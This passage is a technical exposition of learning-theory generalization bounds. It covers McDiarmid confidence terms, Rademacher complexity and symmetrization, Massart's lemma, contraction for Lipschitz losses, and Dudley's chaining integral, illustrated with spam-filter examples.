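Bartlett and Mendelson have a general risk bound, Theorem 8 of their 2002 paper, in which several such losses of sharpness accumulate. The theorem concerns a loss in [0, 1] and a cost function φ, also in [0, 1], that is never smaller than the loss. Here φ(y, a) is the cost of the answer a when the correct label is y. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of every model f in the class is at most its average cost on the sample, plus a complexity term, plus

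√(8 ln(2/δ)/n).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.054, more than four times the 0.012 that suffices.

Bartlett and Mendelson first centre the costs by replacing φ(y, f(x)) with φ(y, f(x)) − φ(y, 0), where φ(y, 0) is the cost of answering 0. Centring helps with the complexity term, because their lemma relating the complexity of the costs to that of the models' outputs requires a function that is 0 at 0. But a centred cost lies in [−1, 1], so one example can change the largest centred gap by up to 2/n instead of 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality with failure probability δ/2 then gives a margin of √(2 ln(2/δ)/n), or 0.027.

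Bartlett and Mendelson subtract the loss from answering 0, and the sample average of this loss can also differ from its expected value. They bound this gap separately with the remaining δ/2 and allow another 0.027 for it, so the two margins add up to √(8 ln(2/δ)/n). Even within this approach, the second margin is larger than necessary. The loss from answering 0 lies in [0, 1], so its margin is only 0.014, which would reduce the total to 0.041.

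Applying McDiarmid's inequality before centring removes all the excess. The uncentred costs lie in [0, 1], so replacing one example changes their largest gap by at most 1/n, and one use of the inequality gives √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). One can then centre the costs inside the expectation, because the largest uncentred gap equals the largest centred gap plus the gap for the answer 0, which averages to zero. The complexity term is therefore the same as in Theorem 8, while the confidence term falls from 0.054 to 0.012. For 0–1 loss, Bartlett and Mendelson apply the inequality to uncentred losses in an appendix and obtain the sharp constant.

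Splitting δ also widens the margin unnecessarily, but by less. It replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which makes the margin 11% wider at δ = 0.05 and 2.5% wider at δ = 10⁻⁶. Bartlett and Mendelson also quote a bound of Koltchinskii and Panchenko for classifiers with real-valued outputs, whose confidence term is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The argument in the previous paragraphs proves the same bound with ln(1/δ).

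The following comparison uses B = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Derivation | Confidence term | Value at n = 10,000 | Examples for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range, whole δ | √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) | 0.0122 | 14,979 |
| True range, δ split in two | √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) | 0.0136 | 18,445 |
| Doubled range, whole δ | √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.0245 | 59,915 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson's Theorem 8 | √(8 ln(2/δ)/n) | 0.0543 | 295,111 |

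Even when a result involves two random quantities, splitting δ may be unnecessary. Suppose that training returns the model ĥ with the lowest training loss, and let h* be the model in H with the lowest expected loss. Since R̂_S(ĥ) ≤ R̂_S(h*),

R(ĥ) − R(h*) ≤ Φ(S) + (R̂_S(h*) − R(h*)).

Sutherland bounds Φ(S) with McDiarmid's inequality and the bracket with Hoeffding's, each with failure probability δ/2. The two margins add up to B√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), or 0.0272 in the running example. Replacing one example changes the whole right side by at most 2B/n, and the right side has mean E Φ(S) because the bracket averages to zero. Applying McDiarmid's inequality once to the right side, with failure probability δ, therefore gives a margin of B√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), or 0.0245. Applying McDiarmid's inequality once to a sum of random quantities never gives a wider margin than applying it to each quantity separately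 and adding the margins.

### One-sided and absolute gaps

To limit a model's expected loss from above, it is enough to bound Φ(S), which measures only how far training losses fall below expected losses. Someone who wants a lower limit on the expected loss as well must bound the absolute gap

Ψ(S) = sup over h in H of |R(h) − R̂_S(h)|.

One method bounds the gap in each direction separately. The largest value of R̂_S(h) − R(h) has the same bounded differences as Φ(S), so each direction has the margin B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with failure probability δ/2. By the union bound, both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

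It is also possible to apply McDiarmid's inequality directly to Ψ(S). Taking absolute values cannot increase the difference between two numbers, so one example still changes Ψ(S) by at most B/n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Ψ(S) ≤ E Ψ(S) + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Sonoda and colleagues use this direct method, so their theorem covers absolute gaps with ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ). The drawback is that the average of Ψ(S) may exceed the average of Φ(S). For a single filter that guesses by coin toss, E Φ(S) is 0, but with 10,000 messages E Ψ(S) is about 0.004. The direct method gives a total of 0.016, while treating the two directions separately gives 0.014.

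The averages are equal for some classes. Suppose that for every filter in H, H also contains the filter that gives the opposite answers. With 0–1 loss, the opposite filter has expected loss 1 − R(h) and training loss 1 − R̂_S(h), so its gap is the negative of the original one. Ψ(S) and Φ(S) are therefore equal on every sample, and the bound on absolute gaps is no looser than the bound on signed gaps.

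A two-sided bound on Ψ(S) is different from a two-sided bound on the deviation of Φ(S) from its mean. Deriving the second from McDiarmid's inequality requires ln(2/δ), but an upper bound on expected loss can fail only when Φ(S) is unusually large.

### Why the constant cannot be smaller in general

The coin-toss example for the 2 in McDiarmid's exponent also applies to Φ(S). Suppose H contains one model, whose loss on each message is set to 0 or B by a fair coin toss. Then Φ(S) has mean 0 and standard deviation B/(2√n), which equals the sub-Gaussian parameter from McDiarmid's inequality.

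No smaller parameter is possible for this model. Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, explain why the variance proxy σ² is never less than the variance. For λ near 0, ln E exp(λ(X − EX)) is approximately λ²Var(X)/2, and the sub-Gaussian condition requires it to be at most λ²σ²/2. A general confidence term must cover the coin, so no argument based only on B, n and the sub-Gaussian property can reduce the constant.

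Knowing more about the losses can reduce the confidence term. If a 0–1 loss has mean μ other than 1/2, the smallest variance proxy σ² for one example is (1/2 − μ)/ln(1/μ − 1), according to Arbel and colleagues. For a filter that errs on 3% of messages, this gives σ = 0.37 instead of 0.5 and lowers the confidence term from 0.0122 to 0.0090. But μ is the expected loss, the unknown we are trying to bound. Esposito and colleagues similarly replace c_i²/4 in McDiarmid's inequality with constants that depend on the distribution of the inputs. In the version that uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, these constants are never larger than c_i²/4.

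A sharp sub-Gaussian parameter does not make the margin exact at every δ. For 10,000 fair coin flips, the normal tail is about 0.7% at the deviation where McDiarmid's inequality gives 5%. *On the normal approximation to symmetric binomial distributions* (Hipp and Mattner, 2005) gives 1/√(2πn) as the best possible bound of order 1/√n on the error of the normal approximation. This is 0.004 for n = 10,000, so the true probability is within about 0.4 percentage points of the normal tail. A margin of about 0.0082 would be enough for 95% confidence. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the normal margin is 0.0238, much closer to the 0.0263 from McDiarmid's inequality.

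An error limit of 0.004 is too coarse to confirm probabilities as small as 10⁻⁶, however. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2025), in *Tight Bounds on the Binomial CDF, and the Minimum of i.i.d Binomials*, supply lower limits that remain useful far into the tail. For the fair coin with B = 1, their result implies

P(Φ(S) ≥ ε) ≥ (n + 1)⁻⁴ exp(−nD(ε)),

where D(ε) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin with heads probability 1/2 − ε and a fair one. For small ε, D(ε) is approximately 2ε² + 4ε⁴/3. The upper limit from McDiarmid's inequality is exp(−2nε²), so the leading terms of the exponents agree.

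The factor (n + 1)⁻⁴ makes the lower limit very weak at ordinary confidence levels, but it matters less as n grows with ε fixed. For ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the upper limit is exp(−200) and the lower limit is about exp(−238). For the same ε and n = 1,000,000, the limits are exp(−20,000) and about exp(−20,191), so the exponents differ by less than 1%. The 2 in McDiarmid's exponent can't be replaced by a larger constant, because the upper limit would then fall below this lower limit for some small ε and large enough n.

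The coin is an extreme case, and for larger classes Φ(S) can vary much less. For the lookup tables with coin-toss labels, it does not vary. For the thousand coin-tossing filters, each filter's gap has a standard deviation of 0.005, but the largest of the thousand gaps varies less than any one of them. By the normal approximation, Φ(S) averages about 0.0162 and exceeds 0.0194 on 5% of samples. A margin of 0.0032 above the average, about a quarter of the confidence term, would therefore be enough. Most of the worst-case gap for these filters comes from its average, which McDiarmid's inequality does not determine.

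## Bounding the average gap with random signs

McDiarmid's inequality keeps Φ(S) close to its average, but E Φ(S) depends on the unknown distribution. Symmetrization bounds this average by attaching random signs to the losses on the sample. Koltchinskii in 1981, Pollard in 1982, and Giné and Zinn in 1984 introduced the method to the study of sample averages over classes of functions. For many years it served mainly as a step in proofs. In *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, Koltchinskii (2001) proposed computing the signed average from data and using it as a penalty for choosing from a rich class. The same idea appeared at about the same time in work by Koltchinskii and Panchenko (*Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, 2000), by Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi (*Model Selection and Error Estimation*, 2002), and by Bartlett and Mendelson.

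### The symmetrization inequality

Let σ_1, ..., σ_n be independent fair random signs, each 1 or −1, drawn independently of the sample. (They have nothing to do with the sub-Gaussian parameter σ.) The empirical Rademacher complexity of the losses on a fixed sample S is

Rad_S = E_σ sup over h of (1/n) Σσ_i ℓ(h, z_i),

where the expectation averages over the signs only. The Rademacher complexity Rad_n is the average of Rad_S over samples of size n. The symmetrization inequality is

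E Φ(S) ≤ 2 Rad_n.

The proof starts with an imaginary second sample S′ = (z_1′, ..., z_n′), drawn independently from the same distribution. Since the average of R̂_S′(h) over S′ is R(h),

E Φ(S) = E_S sup_h E_S′[R̂_S′(h) − R̂_S(h)].

Next, exchange the supremum and the inner expectation. For each h, the difference in brackets is at most its supremum over all models, whatever S′ is, so the same holds after averaging over S′. This gives

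E Φ(S) ≤ E sup_h (1/n) Σ(ℓ(h, z_i′) − ℓ(h, z_i)).

Now swap z_i and z_i′ for some of the indices i. Each swap reverses the sign of one difference, but the two examples are independent and have the same distribution, so the expectation stays the same. It is therefore the same for every fixed pattern of signs, and also for random signs:

E sup_h (1/n) Σ(ℓ(h, z_i′) − ℓ(h, z_i)) = E sup_h (1/n) Σσ_i(ℓ(h, z_i′) − ℓ(h, z_i)).

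Finally, split the sum. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the right side is at most

E sup_h (1/n) Σσ_i ℓ(h, z_i′) + E sup_h (1/n) Σ(−σ_i) ℓ(h, z_i).

The signs −σ_i have the same distribution as σ_i, and S′ has the same distribution as S, so both terms equal Rad_n. This completes the proof.

### What the complexity measures

A class with only one model has complexity zero, because its signed losses average to zero. A larger class has positive complexity if, after seeing the signs, one can pick a model whose losses are high where the sign is 1 and low where it is −1. *Infinite Hypothesis Classes* (Dekel and Huang, 2011) describes the signs as randomly dividing the sample into two groups. The complexity measures how far apart a model can make the two groups' total losses.

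For 0–1 loss there is a more concrete description. Write labels and predictions as 1 and −1, so that the loss is (1 − y h(x))/2. The constant 1/2 contributes nothing on average, and s_i = −σ_i y_i is again a fair random sign. Therefore

Rad_S = E sup_h (1/(2n)) Σ s_i h(x_i) = 1/2 − E min_h (share of errors when the labels are s_1, ..., s_n).

The complexity term 2 Rad_S no longer depends on the true labels. It equals 1 minus twice the average error of the best filter in the class on random labels. If the best filter errs on 49% of random labels, the term is 0.02. If it errs on 40%, the term is 0.2, and if it can memorise the random labels, the term is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

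For filters that compare a spam score with a threshold, we can compute the complexity almost exactly. If we sort the messages by score and add up their random labels in that order, the running total is a random walk, and the threshold that best fits the labels corresponds to the walk's lowest point. With 10,000 distinct scores, this point is about 79.3 below the start on average, so Rad_S is 79.3/10,000, or 0.0079. The complexity term is 0.016, and adding the confidence term of 0.012 gives a total margin of 0.028. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem gave 0.107 for the same filters.

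The true average gap is smaller still. If all mail is ordinary and the scores are uniform, E Φ(S) is about 0.006.

### How much symmetrization can lose

Consider again the class of finite lookup tables that answer 0 by default, with no message ever recurring. On a given sample, these tables can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. For each draw of the signs, the best table errs exactly where the sign is 1. Its signed average is the share of positive signs, so Rad_n is 1/2 and the complexity term is 1, whatever the labels are. But the average gap depends on the labels:

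| True labels | E Φ(S) | 2 Rad_n |
|---|---|---|
| All mail is spam | 1 | 1 |
| A fair coin decides | 1/2 | 1 |
| All mail is ordinary | 0 | 1 |

If all mail is spam, a table that stores the training messages has training loss 0 and expected loss 1. The symmetrization bound then equals the average gap, so no constant smaller than 2 works for every class. If all mail is ordinary, every table has expected loss 0, so its expected loss never exceeds its training loss. The complexity term is still as large as possible.

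There is therefore no general reverse inequality for Φ(S), but there is one for the absolute gap Ψ(S). In the last row of the table, Ψ(S) is 1, because some table errs on every training message. To prove the reverse inequality, let g_h(z) = ℓ(h, z) − R(h), which has mean zero, and separate the positive signs from the negative ones:

sup_h Σσ_i g_h(z_i) ≤ sup_h Σ_{σ_i = 1} g_h(z_i) + sup_h Σ_{σ_i = −1} (−g_h(z_i)).

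Adding the missing examples to either sum cannot lower its expected supremum, because they contribute zero on average for each h, and the supremum of an average is at most the average of the supremum. So each of the two terms has expectation at most n E Ψ(S).

It remains to return from g_h to the loss itself. Subtract B/2 from every loss, which does not change Rad_n. The expected losses then lie between −B/2 and B/2, and the average of |Σσ_i| is at most √n, so restoring them adds at most B/(2√n) to the complexity. The result is

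E Ψ(S) ≥ Rad_n/2 − B/(4√n).

In Koltchinskii's version for losses in [0, 1], which defines the complexity with an absolute value inside the supremum, the average absolute gap is at most twice the complexity and at least half of it minus 1/(2√n). Apart from this last term, which is 0.005 for n = 10,000, the upper bound is at most four times the average absolute gap. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) derives the upper bound from the one-sided inequality by adding −f to the class for every f in it. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) calls the lower bound a desymmetrization inequality and slightly improves an earlier constant by using Khintchine's inequality, which bounds the typical size of a sum with random signs.

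For the thousand coin-tossing filters, the bound on the average gap is too large by exactly a factor of two. Subtracting 1/2 from their losses leaves values of 1/2 and −1/2 with equal probability, so attaching random signs does not change their joint distribution. The average gap, about 0.016, therefore equals Rad_n, and the complexity term is 0.032. *Improved Rademacher symmetrization through a Wasserstein based measure of asymmetry* (2016) uses near-symmetry of this kind to reduce one coefficient from 8 to 2 in a textbook bound on the variance of a supremum, whose proof uses symmetrization twice.

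### Replacing the expected complexity by the empirical one

Rad_n is still an average over an unknown distribution, whereas Rad_S depends only on the sample. Replacing one example changes Rad_S by at most B/n, since for every pattern of signs it changes each model's signed average by at most B/n. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies to Rad_S as well as to Φ(S). With failure probability δ/2 for each, the two margins are B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for Φ(S) and twice that for 2 Rad_S. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H then satisfies

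R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + 2 Rad_S + 3B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Bartlett and colleagues argue in this way, and so do Dekel and Huang.

A single use of McDiarmid's inequality is better. The difference Φ(S) − 2 Rad_S changes by at most 3B/n when one example changes, and symmetrization shows that its mean is at most zero. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + 2 Rad_S + 3B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 examples, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.037 instead of 0.041. Koltchinskii credits Don Hush and Clint Scovel with suggesting the combined step.

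Using the empirical complexity Rad_S makes the confidence term three times as large as the 0.012 in the basic theorem. If we can bound Rad_S for every possible sample, the same bound applies to the average Rad_n, so we can use the basic theorem and keep the smaller term. For threshold filters with distinct scores, Rad_S is the same on every sample.

When the complexity is small, McDiarmid's inequality also exaggerates how much Rad_S varies. The quantity n Rad_S/B is self-bounding: leaving out one example lowers it by between 0 and 1, and the n possible decreases add up to no more than the quantity itself. An inequality of Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart for such functions gives

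P(Rad_n ≥ Rad_S + ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2B Rad_n)),

compared with exp(−2nε²/B²) from McDiarmid's. It is sharper whenever Rad_n is below B/4. Pellegrina (2021), in *Sharper convergence bounds of Monte Carlo Rademacher Averages through Self-Bounding functions*, rewrites it as a limit that contains only known quantities:

Rad_n ≤ Rad_S + a + √(a² + 2a Rad_S), where a = B ln(1/δ)/n.

If Rad_S is 0.0079 and the failure probability for this step is 0.025, Rad_n exceeds Rad_S by at most 0.0028, compared with the bound of 0.0136 from McDiarmid's inequality. Doubling 0.0028 and adding the 0.0136 margin for Φ(S) gives a total confidence term of 0.019, about half of the 0.037 from the combined step.

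### Massart's finite-class lemma

Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of a finite class. Suppose that the class contains N functions and that Σf(z_i)² ≤ r² for each of them. Then

Rad_S ≤ r√(2 ln N)/n.

Ashish Rastogi's slides *Rademacher Complexity* give the usual proof. Let M be the maximum over the class of Σσ_i f(z_i). For λ > 0, the exponential function is convex, so exp(λ E M) ≤ E exp(λM). The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, and the signs are independent, so

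E exp(λM) ≤ Σ_f Π_i E exp(λσ_i f(z_i)) ≤ N exp(λ²r²/2).

The last step applies Hoeffding's lemma to a variable that takes the values f(z_i) and −f(z_i). Taking logarithms gives E M ≤ (ln N)/λ + λr²/2, and setting λ = √(2 ln N)/r makes the right side equal to r√(2 ln N).

For losses in [0, B], r is at most B√n, so the complexity term is at most 2B√(2 ln N/n). Subtracting B/2 from every loss leaves the complexity unchanged and halves the bound on r, which reduces the bound on the term to B√(2 ln N/n). The leading term of the union bound's margin is B√(ln N/(2n)). For a finite class, symmetrization therefore gives a term four times as large, or twice as large if the loss is centred first.

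| Method, for N = 1,000 and n = 10,000 | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|
| Massart's lemma, losses in [0, 1] | 0.074 |
| Massart's lemma, losses in [−1/2, 1/2] | 0.037 |
| Massart's argument without symmetrization | 0.019 |
| Coin-tossing filters, actual average | 0.016 |

The third row of this table comes from applying Massart's argument directly to the gaps R(h) − R̂_S(h), which are averages of independent variables with mean zero. The result is B√(ln N/(2n)), so the remaining factor of two comes entirely from symmetrization. The union bound gives a complete margin of 0.022, while the centred lemma and the confidence term together give 0.049, so there is no reason to use symmetrization for a small finite class.

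Massart's lemma has an advantage over the union bound when the class is infinite. The union bound cannot group models that agree on the sample, because their expected losses may differ. After symmetrization, only the losses on the sample matter, so the lemma can be applied to the patterns of losses instead of the models. Thresholds can produce 10,001 patterns on 10,000 messages, which gives a complexity term of 0.043. The random-walk calculation gave a smaller value, 0.016, because neighbouring thresholds have nearly identical losses, a fact the lemma does not use.

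Linear filters on ten features can produce every possible labelling of at most 11 points. A standard counting result then limits the number of labellings of n points to (en/11)^11. For n = 10,000, the complexity term is 0.131 and the total margin is 0.143. Rounding the parameters to 64 bits gave a margin of 0.16, and the new margin does not depend on the number format. Covering numbers can reduce the margin further by using the distances between loss patterns.

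### Lipschitz losses and linear filters

Many filters compute a real-valued score h(x) and then apply a loss function to it. Suppose the loss on example i is φ_i(h(x_i)), where each φ_i is L-Lipschitz, meaning that |φ_i(a) − φ_i(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for all a and b. By the contraction lemma, the complexity of the losses is at most L times the complexity of the scores, so we only need to bound the complexity of the scores.

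Sutherland proves this by replacing one φ_i at a time. Take L = 1, fix the signs σ_2, ..., σ_n, and let A(h) be the part of the signed sum that comes from examples 2 to n. Averaging the supremum over the two values of σ_1 gives

(1/2) sup over h and h′ of [φ_1(h(x_1)) − φ_1(h′(x_1)) + A(h) + A(h′)].

The difference of the two φ_1 terms is at most |h(x_1) − h′(x_1)|. Exchanging h and h′ does not change A(h) + A(h′), so the supremum stays the same without the absolute value. The resulting bound is the original average with h(x_1) in place of φ_1(h(x_1)). Repeating this for the other examples proves the case L = 1, and rescaling the scores proves the other cases.

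The 0–1 loss is not Lipschitz, because it jumps at a score of zero. A common substitute is the ramp loss, a function of the margin u = y h(x), where the label y is 1 or −1. It is 1 for u ≤ 0, decreases linearly to 0 at u = γ, and is 0 for larger u. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and it is Lipschitz with L = 1/γ. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on the expected ramp loss is also an upper bound on the probability of error.

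For linear scores h(x) = w·x, with weights of norm at most W and inputs of norm at most X, the supremum has a closed form. The best w of norm W points in the direction of Σσ_i x_i, so

Rad_S = (W/n) E‖Σσ_i x_i‖ ≤ (W/n)√(Σ‖x_i‖²) ≤ WX/√n.

The first inequality holds because the mean of a variable is at most the square root of its mean square. In the mean square, the products of different signs average to zero and leave only Σ‖x_i‖². The number of features does not appear in the bound. The same calculation works with the kernel value k(x_i, x_i) in place of ‖x_i‖² for kernel methods, which can use infinitely many features.

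Let W = X = 1, γ = 0.5 and n = 10,000. The scores then have complexity at most 0.01 and the ramp losses at most 0.02, so the complexity term is at most 0.04. With 95% confidence, the error probability of every such filter is at most its average ramp loss on the sample plus 0.052. This bound is useful only if training achieves large margins, because correctly classified messages with margins below 0.5 still add to the ramp loss.

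Bartlett and Mendelson have a theorem for the same setting whose margin is

(4W/(γn))√(Σk(x_i, x_i)) + (8/γ + 1)√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)),

or 0.33 with these numbers. Their complexity part is 0.08 instead of 0.04 because contraction costs an extra factor of 2 when the definition of complexity contains an absolute value. The remaining 0.25 arises mostly because they move from expected to empirical complexity for the scores, and then multiply the error by 1/γ. One can make that move for the ramp losses instead, whose range is 1 whatever γ is. The confidence term is then 0.037 and the total 0.077, even if the norms of the inputs are known only on the sample.

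Complexity also stays the same when a class grows to include all weighted averages of its members. For fixed signs, the signed sum of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the members' signed sums, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A weighted vote among a thousand filters with outputs 1 and −1 therefore has complexity at most 0.037, although there are infinitely many ways to choose the weights. With γ = 0.5, the complexity term for the vote is at most 0.15. *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers* (Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2002) uses this kind of argument to study boosting, which trains many simple classifiers and combines their votes.

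### Estimating the complexity by simulation

For 10,000 examples there are 2^10,000 patterns of signs, too many to average over. Bartlett and colleagues suggest drawing a few patterns at random, finding the supremum for each and averaging the results. With k patterns and centred losses, the estimate falls short of Rad_S by more than B√(ln(1/δ)/(2kn)) with probability at most δ, by McDiarmid's inequality applied to the kn signs. For δ = 0.05 and B = 1, this margin is 0.012 for one pattern and 0.004 for ten.

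A single draw of random signs can be enough to estimate the complexity term. Theorem 11 in Bartlett and Mendelson bounds the difference between the expected complexity and its value on one sample with one draw of signs. For 0–1 loss and n = 10,000, it implies that this estimate is within 0.027 of the true value with 95% confidence.

It is more efficient to put the single draw directly into the bound. Treat each example and its sign as a pair, and let T be the supremum of the signed average of the centred losses. Replacing a pair changes T by at most B/n and Φ(S) − 2T by at most 3B/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

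R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + 2T + 3B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

with the same confidence term as for the exact Rad_S. For 0–1 loss, one only has to give the messages random labels and find the filter in the class with the fewest errors on them. If it errs on 47% of the random labels, the complexity term is 0.06 and the total margin 0.097.

Without centring, the factor 3 becomes 5, as in Koltchinskii. Dekel and Huang also obtain 5, but they use McDiarmid's inequality three times. For a total failure probability of 0.05, their confidence term is 0.072, almost twice the 0.037 needed.

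For many classes, including linear filters with 0–1 loss, finding the filter with the fewest errors is a hard optimisation problem. Suppose that a search stops at 49% errors on the random labels although the class contains a filter with 47%. The complexity term then appears to be 0.02 instead of 0.06, and the stated confidence is no longer justified. A proven lower limit on the number of errors would be safe to use instead. Bartlett and colleagues point out that if the algorithm actually minimises over a smaller class, the bound still holds for that class. The smaller class must be fixed before anyone sees the data, and the final model must belong to it.

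Bartlett and colleagues also propose a method that needs no random signs. It divides the sample into halves and finds the maximum discrepancy, which is the largest difference, over all models, between the average losses on the two halves. For 0–1 loss, this again requires training only once, after flipping the labels in one half. The average of the maximum discrepancy is at least E Φ(S), and replacing one example changes the discrepancy by at most 2B/n, so it can replace 2T in the bound without changing the confidence term. Theorem 5 in Bartlett and Mendelson includes a bound of this type, with the confidence term written as √(9 ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is the same expression with the 3 moved inside the root.

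Pellegrina sharpens the simulation step by showing that the simulated average is itself close to self-bounding. Let s be the largest mean squared loss of any model on the sample. For losses in [0, 1], the probability that k patterns underestimate Rad_S by ε or more is at most

exp(−knε²/(4(Rad_S + s))), for ε up to Rad_S.

If every filter in the class errs on at most 3% of the sample and Rad_S is 0.005, ten patterns give a margin of 0.002 instead of 0.004. But this improves on McDiarmid's inequality with centred losses only if Rad_S + s is below 1/8. A single filter that errs on more than 12.5% of the sample removes the advantage, and most rich classes contain many such filters.

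Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000) exclude poor models. For a model with training loss 0, they first bound the expected loss using the whole class, then recompute the complexity using only models with small training losses, and repeat. They also report that Lozano compared the simpler Rademacher penalty, which uses the whole class, with cross-validation and a penalty based on Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory. The Rademacher penalty performed best on the test problem, which was learning unions of intervals.

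### Factors of 2 and absolute values

Some works include the factor 2 from symmetrization in their definition of Rademacher complexity, and some take the absolute value of the signed sum, so one has to check the definitions before combining formulas from different works.

| Work | Factor before the sum | Absolute value | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutherland, Pellegrina | 1/n | no | twice the complexity |
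| Rastogi, Dekel and Huang | 2/n | no | the complexity |
| Koltchinskii, Koltchinskii and Panchenko, Sonoda and colleagues | 1/n | yes | twice the complexity |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | 2/n | yes | the complexity |

The factor only changes the notation, but the absolute value can make the complexity of even a single filter positive, as it did for the perfect filter with shifted losses. A definition with the absolute value also covers training losses above expected losses. Dekel and Huang state their theorem for the absolute gap, but their definition has no absolute value and their proof covers only expected losses above training losses.

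## Bounding the average gap with covers and chaining

Massart's lemma counts two threshold filters as two patterns whether they disagree on one message out of 10,000 or on half the messages. When losses are real-valued, almost every model has its own pattern, so an infinite class usually has infinitely many patterns and the lemma alone gives no finite bound. A cover solves both problems by grouping models whose losses are close, so only the groups need counting.

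### One cover

Hold the sample fixed, and measure the distance between two functions by the root mean square of their difference on it:

‖f − g‖ = √((1/n) Σ(f(z_i) − g(z_i))²).

The functions are the losses of the models in H. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions needed for every function in the class to be within distance ε of one of them. If f and g are the 0–1 losses of two filters, ‖f − g‖² is the share of messages in the sample on which exactly one filter is wrong, so filters within distance 0.1 of each other disagree on at most 1% of the sample.

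Let the losses lie in [0, 1], and let c(f) be the function in the cover that is nearest to f. The signed average of f is the signed average of c(f) plus that of the remainder f − c(f). There are only N(ε) possible functions c(f), so Massart's lemma bounds the first part by √(2 ln N(ε)/n) on average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the signed average of any function g is at most ‖g‖, whatever the signs are, so the second part is at most ε. Therefore

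Rad_S ≤ ε + √(2 ln N(ε)/n).

Suppose the filters are linear, with d features and weights w of norm at most 1. Suppose also that, on the sample, each feature has mean square 1 and the product of any two different features averages to zero. Let the loss be a 1-Lipschitz function of the score with values in [0, 1], such as the ramp loss with γ = 1. The distance between the losses of two filters is then at most ‖w − w′‖, so a cover of the weights gives a cover of the losses.

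To build one, choose as many weight vectors as possible that are more than ε apart. Any other vector must lie within ε of a chosen one, or we could have added it. The balls of radius ε/2 around the chosen vectors do not overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 2/ε)^d of them, which is at most (3/ε)^d for ε ≤ 1. Hence

ln N(ε) ≤ d ln(3/ε).

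With ε = 1/√n, the bound on Rad_S becomes 1/√n + √(2d ln(3√n)/n), which is of order √(d ln n/n). The factor ln n appears because the cover has to become finer as the sample grows, since otherwise the first term, ε, would stay fixed while the second term shrank.

The Cauchy–Schwarz step gives a loose bound because it allows for signs that match the remainder perfectly. For a single remainder of size ε, random signs give an average of only about ε/√n. We cannot use this smaller value for all remainders at once, but we can approximate the remainders with a second, finer cover and continue in the same way.

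### Dudley's integral

Chaining, a method that goes back to Kolmogorov, repeats the approximation at ever finer scales. Dudley used it to bound a supremum by an integral over covering numbers. The following short proof for Rademacher complexity is from Kakade's *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*.

Let D be the largest value of ‖f‖ in the class, which is at most 1 for losses in [0, 1]. Set ε_j = D/2^j, so that each scale is half the previous one. Let T_0 contain only the zero function, which is within D of everything in the class, and let T_j be a smallest cover at distance ε_j. Write c_j(f) for the member of T_j nearest to f. Since c_0(f) = 0, the intermediate terms cancel in the telescoping sum

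f = [f − c_N(f)] + Σ_{j=1}^{N} [c_j(f) − c_{j−1}(f)].

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the first bracket contributes at most ε_N. Each of the other brackets is a link between two neighbouring covers. By the triangle inequality, its length is at most

‖c_j(f) − f‖ + ‖f − c_{j−1}(f)‖ ≤ ε_j + 2ε_j = 3ε_j.

There are at most N(ε_j)N(ε_{j−1}) ≤ N(ε_j)² different links at level j, however many functions the class contains. Massart's lemma bounds their expected largest signed average by

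3ε_j √(2 ln(N(ε_j)²)/n) = 6ε_j √(ln N(ε_j)/n).

Adding up the levels gives

Rad_S ≤ ε_N + 6 Σ_{j=1}^{N} ε_j √(ln N(ε_j)/n).

To turn the sum into an integral, write ε_j = 2(ε_j − ε_{j+1}). Covering numbers do not decrease as ε gets smaller, so √(ln N(ε)) is at least √(ln N(ε_j)) everywhere between ε_{j+1} and ε_j. Each term of the sum is therefore at most twice the integral of √(ln N(ε)/n) over that interval, and

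Rad_S ≤ ε_N + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε, from ε_{N+1} to D/2.

It remains to decide where to stop. For a chosen cut-off α > 0, let N be the last level with ε_N > 2α. Then ε_{N+1} lies between α and 2α, so ε_N is at most 4α, which gives Dudley's bound with a cut-off:

Rad_S ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε, from α to D/2.

If D ≤ 2α, no such level exists, but then Rad_S ≤ D ≤ 2α anyway. We can choose the α that gives the smallest result. The 12 is the product of 3 from the triangle inequality, 2 from the squared number of links and 2 from replacing the sum by an integral.

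Most published versions integrate beyond D/2. Kakade integrates to infinity, and the *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* integrates to D. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) uses the constant 10 instead of 12. Sonoda and colleagues include a Dudley-type bound in their Lean proofs.

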